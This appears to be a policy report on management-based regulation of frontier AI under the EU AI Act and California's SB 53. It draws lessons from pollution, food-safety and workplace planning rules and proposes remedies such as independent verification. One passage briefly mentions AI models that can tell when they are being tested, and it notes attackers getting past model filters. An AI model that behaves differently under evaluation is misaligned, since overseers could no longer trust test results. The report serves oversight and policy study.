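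Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, classify the risk-management duty in Article 9 of the AI Act as management-based, because it requires a "continuous iterative process" of finding and addressing risks. The safety frameworks that large developers must write under California's SB 53 are similar. Coglianese and Crum favour such rules for AI because it has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to specify every safeguard. They also warn that good results are "never guaranteed".

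### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states ordered factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, but did not dictate the methods or the size of the reduction. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere. It used data on just over 31,000 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants publish their yearly releases.

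*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final grant report, found that plants under the planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than other plants. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The comparison adjusted for differences between plants and between states, including the states' other environmental rules. The effect appears to have lasted about six years, perhaps because plants found the cheap improvements in their first plans and had little left to find in later ones.

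A duty to plan can work without a duty to act if planning turns up improvements that pay for themselves. A firm that has to measure its solvent losses may discover that a $5,000 lid would save $8,000 of solvent a year. But if every reduction is expensive, the firm will write its plan and change little. Similarly, planning may lead an AI developer to improve its security, which also protects its trade secrets. Planning is much less likely to make the developer postpone a profitable release.

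The pollution figures have a weakness, because plants report their own releases and only have to report a chemical if their use of it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals, then reduces its use of one to just below the threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to about 500, while its real releases may hardly change. Stavins and Miller estimate that such cases could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts. Plants in other states could also drop below the federal thresholds, so this would explain Bennear's result only if planning laws made plants more likely to do so.

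Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes had a smaller effect, reducing a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. Many of these programmes offered advice, grants or awards, and some charged filing fees or penalised plants that failed to report. The fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

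Closer monitoring can also make a firm's figures look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that when regulators became better able to monitor plants, reported pollution could rise or fall, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A rise in the safety incidents that AI developers report could therefore mean that oversight has improved.

Stavins and Miller, however, found that chlorine plants that had to publish their releases were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology. Bui and Kapon list several voluntary programmes that some studies found effective and others did not. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2012) reviewed the American experience with several kinds of flexible rules and judged the gains marginal and sometimes only potential.

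### Food and workplace safety

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) introduced a planning rule, known as HACCP, for meat and poultry plants. Each plant must list what could contaminate its food at every stage and identify the steps where it can control the danger, such as cooking. It then sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature, and decides what to do if a batch fails to meet it.

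After the rule took effect, the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report these figures but caution that they don't account for other causes. The plants had to do more than plan, because the USDA also set limits for Salmonella and tested for it.

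A later USDA study attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples to rules about how plants operate and two thirds to managers' own decisions. Customers may have influenced those decisions. *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality* found that market pressure and flexible rules improved meat and poultry safety more than rigid rules did.

The plans were often poor. The USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors once a year, and on about half the visits the production line they had chosen to inspect wasn't running,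 so they only read the paperwork.

Salmonella therefore declined even though many plans were probably defective. Incomplete planning may still have helped, or the testing and the customers may have caused most of the decline. Coglianese and Lazer also note that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors won't notice and that would be expensive to fix. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because a developer may be the only one who knows what its unreleased model can do.

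Planning also helps little if the firm has no good way to control the hazard. The FDA expected half the benefit of its seafood rule to come from fewer illnesses caused by raw oysters, but those illnesses increased, according to the Mercatus Center, a think tank that is often critical of regulation. Better reporting could explain part of the increase, but processors of raw oysters also have no cooking step to kill the bacteria. AI developers similarly have no reliable solution yet for models that can tell when they are being tested, even if their plans list the problem.

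Some of the evidence on food is more encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after planning rules came in. But the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* cites a study that found the costs of the USDA rule could "plausibly exceed" its benefits.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that what inspectors look for matters. California requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND evaluated the rule in 2012. Injuries fell by more than 20% in the two years after inspectors cited a firm for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate accidents. The researchers found no such benefit when inspectors cited a firm only for lacking the document, as they did in about 80% of citations. Inspectors may have looked harder at firms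 that had just had an unusually bad year, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied safety in mines and concluded that planning rules depend on the "cultural commitment" of the people who have to implement them (cited in Carrigan, 2020).

### How people act on vague instructions

In *Behavioral Equity*, Feldman and Smith (2013) distinguish between evading a duty, complying with it, and doing better than it requires, which they call performance. They argue that a vague duty can encourage performance because a detailed list may replace people's own wish to do good work with a wish to finish the list. But vagueness also lets basically honest people persuade themselves that the most convenient reading is correct, whereas economic models usually assume that only dishonest people look for loopholes.

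In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman tested how vagueness affects compliance. They asked several hundred students in Israel and the US how they would act in an imagined situation. In some versions the law was unclear, and in others it was clear but the authorities might not enforce it. The expected penalty was the same, yet the students were less willing to comply when the law was unclear. They seem to have treated vagueness, but not weak enforcement, as an excuse.

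In a 2018 experiment, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith asked people to edit a document, giving some of them detailed instructions and others vague ones. They also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether someone would review the work. They expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance when combined with monitoring, and to work better when combined with an appeal to good faith. They mainly found that people performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones. They limit this conclusion to tasks for which people need guidance, such as editing.

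Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is surely such a task. An engineer given a list of known attacks and asked to look for others will probably find more dangerous capabilities than an engineer told to "assess systemic risk". The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that vague wording alone makes people try harder.

Feldman and Smith recommend narrow rules where evasion would do society more harm than extra effort would do good, as in much of tax law. On that reasoning, lawmakers should write narrow rules for reporting incidents and counting training computation, and broader ones for searching for unknown dangers. Feldman and Smith also think moral language may encourage conscientious people to do more than the minimum, while people looking for loopholes respond mainly to the prospect that a court will later judge their conduct.

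These results apply only loosely to companies, because the participants were students who decided alone and had little at stake. In a company, an engineer or risk officer may object to a convenient reading of the law, but the company can also pay lawyers to look for one. The earlier experiments with chief financial officers are closer to corporate decisions, and in those a vague standard led to more cautious accounts. These officers are used to justifying their choices to auditors and regulators, while the students answered to nobody. An AI developer's response to a vague duty may likewise depend on whether it expects to have to justify its choices.

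### What frontier AI regulation has and lacks

The evidence suggests that firms are more likely to do real safety work under an open-ended duty when five conditions hold. The table shows how far the rules for the most advanced AI models met these conditions in early December 2026.

| Condition | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can measure the outcome | Partly: developers must test for dangerous capabilities, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe | Partly: developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
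| A regulator can check firms' claims | Partly: the AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but has few safety staff | Hardly: the state receives incident reports and risk summaries, but doesn't test models |
| The penalty is credible | Not yet: fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission hasn't imposed any | Hardly: the maximum is $1 million per violation |
| Safety staff have authority | Partly: companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to assign responsibility and resources | Partly: the law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to describe their internal governance |
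| Liability or customers reward safety | Partly: new product liability rules cover software, but only some kinds of harm | Partly: ordinary liability law applies, and SB 53 gives injured people no new right to sue |

Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. Governments often require firms to plan because they can't measure the outcome, but the best evidence that such rules work comes from toxic chemicals and Salmonella, which can be measured. Stavins and Miller's model suggests that a planning rule can still help if the regulator can observe the planning and if better planning reliably reduces the risk. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for AI catastrophes. Developers and regulators can measure some narrower outcomes, such as how often an attacker gets past a model's filters, so vague duties are more likely to make firms invest in improving those.

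The AI Office has one advantage over the USDA because it supervises few enough frontier developers to read all their frameworks. Officials in the USDA's two largest inspection districts expected to need up to five more years to review every plant's plan. But the AI Office also has to judge whether a framework covers the right dangers, which USDA inspectors could not do for plants' plans.

The EU's penalty would be large if the Commission used it. In France, the threat of fines changed consent banners only after the regulator had imposed some, so AI developers may not take the EU's threat seriously until there is a first case. A developer could lose more by delaying a release for a week than by paying California's maximum penalty, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

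A safety team has authority if it can delay a release or get the computing power it needs for tests. Few frameworks describe in detail the role of a senior executive in charge of risk. The uneven influence of privacy officers suggests that a title alone would not give that executive authority.

Liability should become a stronger incentive in Europe. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability law will cover software newly placed on the market, and claimants won't have to prove that the developer was careless. They can claim for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for a job they missed out on because of faulty CV-screening software.

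Customers reward reliability more than protection against rare disasters, but regulating the customers can change this. In the chlorine industry, cleaner technology spread partly because environmental rules on the paper and chemical industries reduced their demand for chlorine, which pushed older plants to close. Stavins and Miller also mention that Ford and General Motors began requiring suppliers to have certified environmental management systems. Banks, hospitals and governments could similarly refuse to buy from AI developers that don't allow outside testing.

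### Six remedies and their drawbacks

If standards remain late, the Commission could write common specifications, which give firms the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A specification on accuracy would give an inspector of the CV program a definite claim to check. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission do this only if it has first asked for standards and not received suitable ones. By October 2026 it hadn't asked for any.

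The main objection is that officials would have to quickly resolve questions that expert committees have failed to settle in more than three years. A developer might also have to rebuild its tests, because the Commission must withdraw a common specification once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements. Coglianese and Lazer also object more generally that very specific requirements remove the freedom that makes planning rules useful.

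Official interpretation of the Code is quicker. The European Commission report on Commitment 8 concentrates on who is responsible for each part of risk management, the area it identifies as most in need of clarification. The Code requires firms to give these people resources, including access to information. A head of risk who had been shut out of a project could use the report to argue for access, so the report might give safety staff more authority.

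But guidance can become another rule for firms to game. The FDA's guidance on its seafood rule let processors use other methods if they could show scientifically that these were just as safe. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat such guidance as binding anyway. British firms similarly turned broad accounting principles back into detailed rules. A careful AI developer might give up a better test because the guidance doesn't mention it, and a less careful one might do only what the guidance lists. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking what a safeguard achieved as well as whether it exists. For example, it could ask for a case where the head of risk delayed a release.

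Regulatory sandboxes would help regulators learn how to check firms' claims, but Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many developers will want to join one. Joining is voluntary, a developer that completes a sandbox gets no presumption of conformity, and the authority can't relax the Act's requirements during testing. Developers may also worry about sharing confidential information with the authority that supervises them.

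The danger for everyone else is that national authorities will interpret the Act differently and developers will choose the most lenient authority. Sandboxes are also expensive to run and help only the firms that take part. Financial regulators have used them since 2016, but Ahern finds little research on whether they work. The Act's sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems, so they would help the developer of the CV program more than a frontier developer.

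A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a firm that meets certain conditions. The AI Act already contains one. Authorities can't fine a sandbox participant under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes. A broader safe harbour could encourage investment by removing firms' fear that an honest attempt will later look inadequate. But if the conditions are mostly about documents, it would reward cosmetic compliance, as American law did when it reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes.

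A narrower safe harbour could protect information instead of conduct. American authorities have assured firms that they will generally not use internal environmental audits against them, and Coglianese and Crum describe an anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots. The AI Office could promise not to fine a developer for a near miss that it reported promptly. This would make developers' claims easier to check. A developer might report problems just to gain immunity, so the protection should end if the developer doesn't fix them.

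Frontier AI regulation most lacks measurable outcomes and a regulator able to check claims, and independent verification would do the most to supply both. Outside evaluators could repeat a developer's tests on the version it plans to release, with the same access as the developer's own staff. Inspectors could compare the amount of computation a developer says it used for training with data-centre records. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers have a reason to go easy on the firms that pay them, so the government has to check the certifier as well as the firm. The AI Office could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

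The main objection to giving outsiders deep access to a model is security, because each of them could leak or steal it. There may also be too few skilled evaluators without ties to a developer. Checking the amount of computation used is less intrusive, but it can show only whether a model is over a legal threshold, not whether it is safe.

The easiest remedy is to require developers to list every change to their safety frameworks. Zhu found that developers often leave changes out of their own accounts of a revision, but software can produce a marked-up copy in seconds. With that copy, the AI Office and outside researchers could immediately see which promises a developer had weakened.

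Readers could still miss an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits in a complete list, so the developer should also have to identify each change that weakens a commitment. A more serious problem is that developers might promise less from the start to avoid having to announce a weaker commitment later. A list of changes also doesn't show whether the developer kept its remaining promises.
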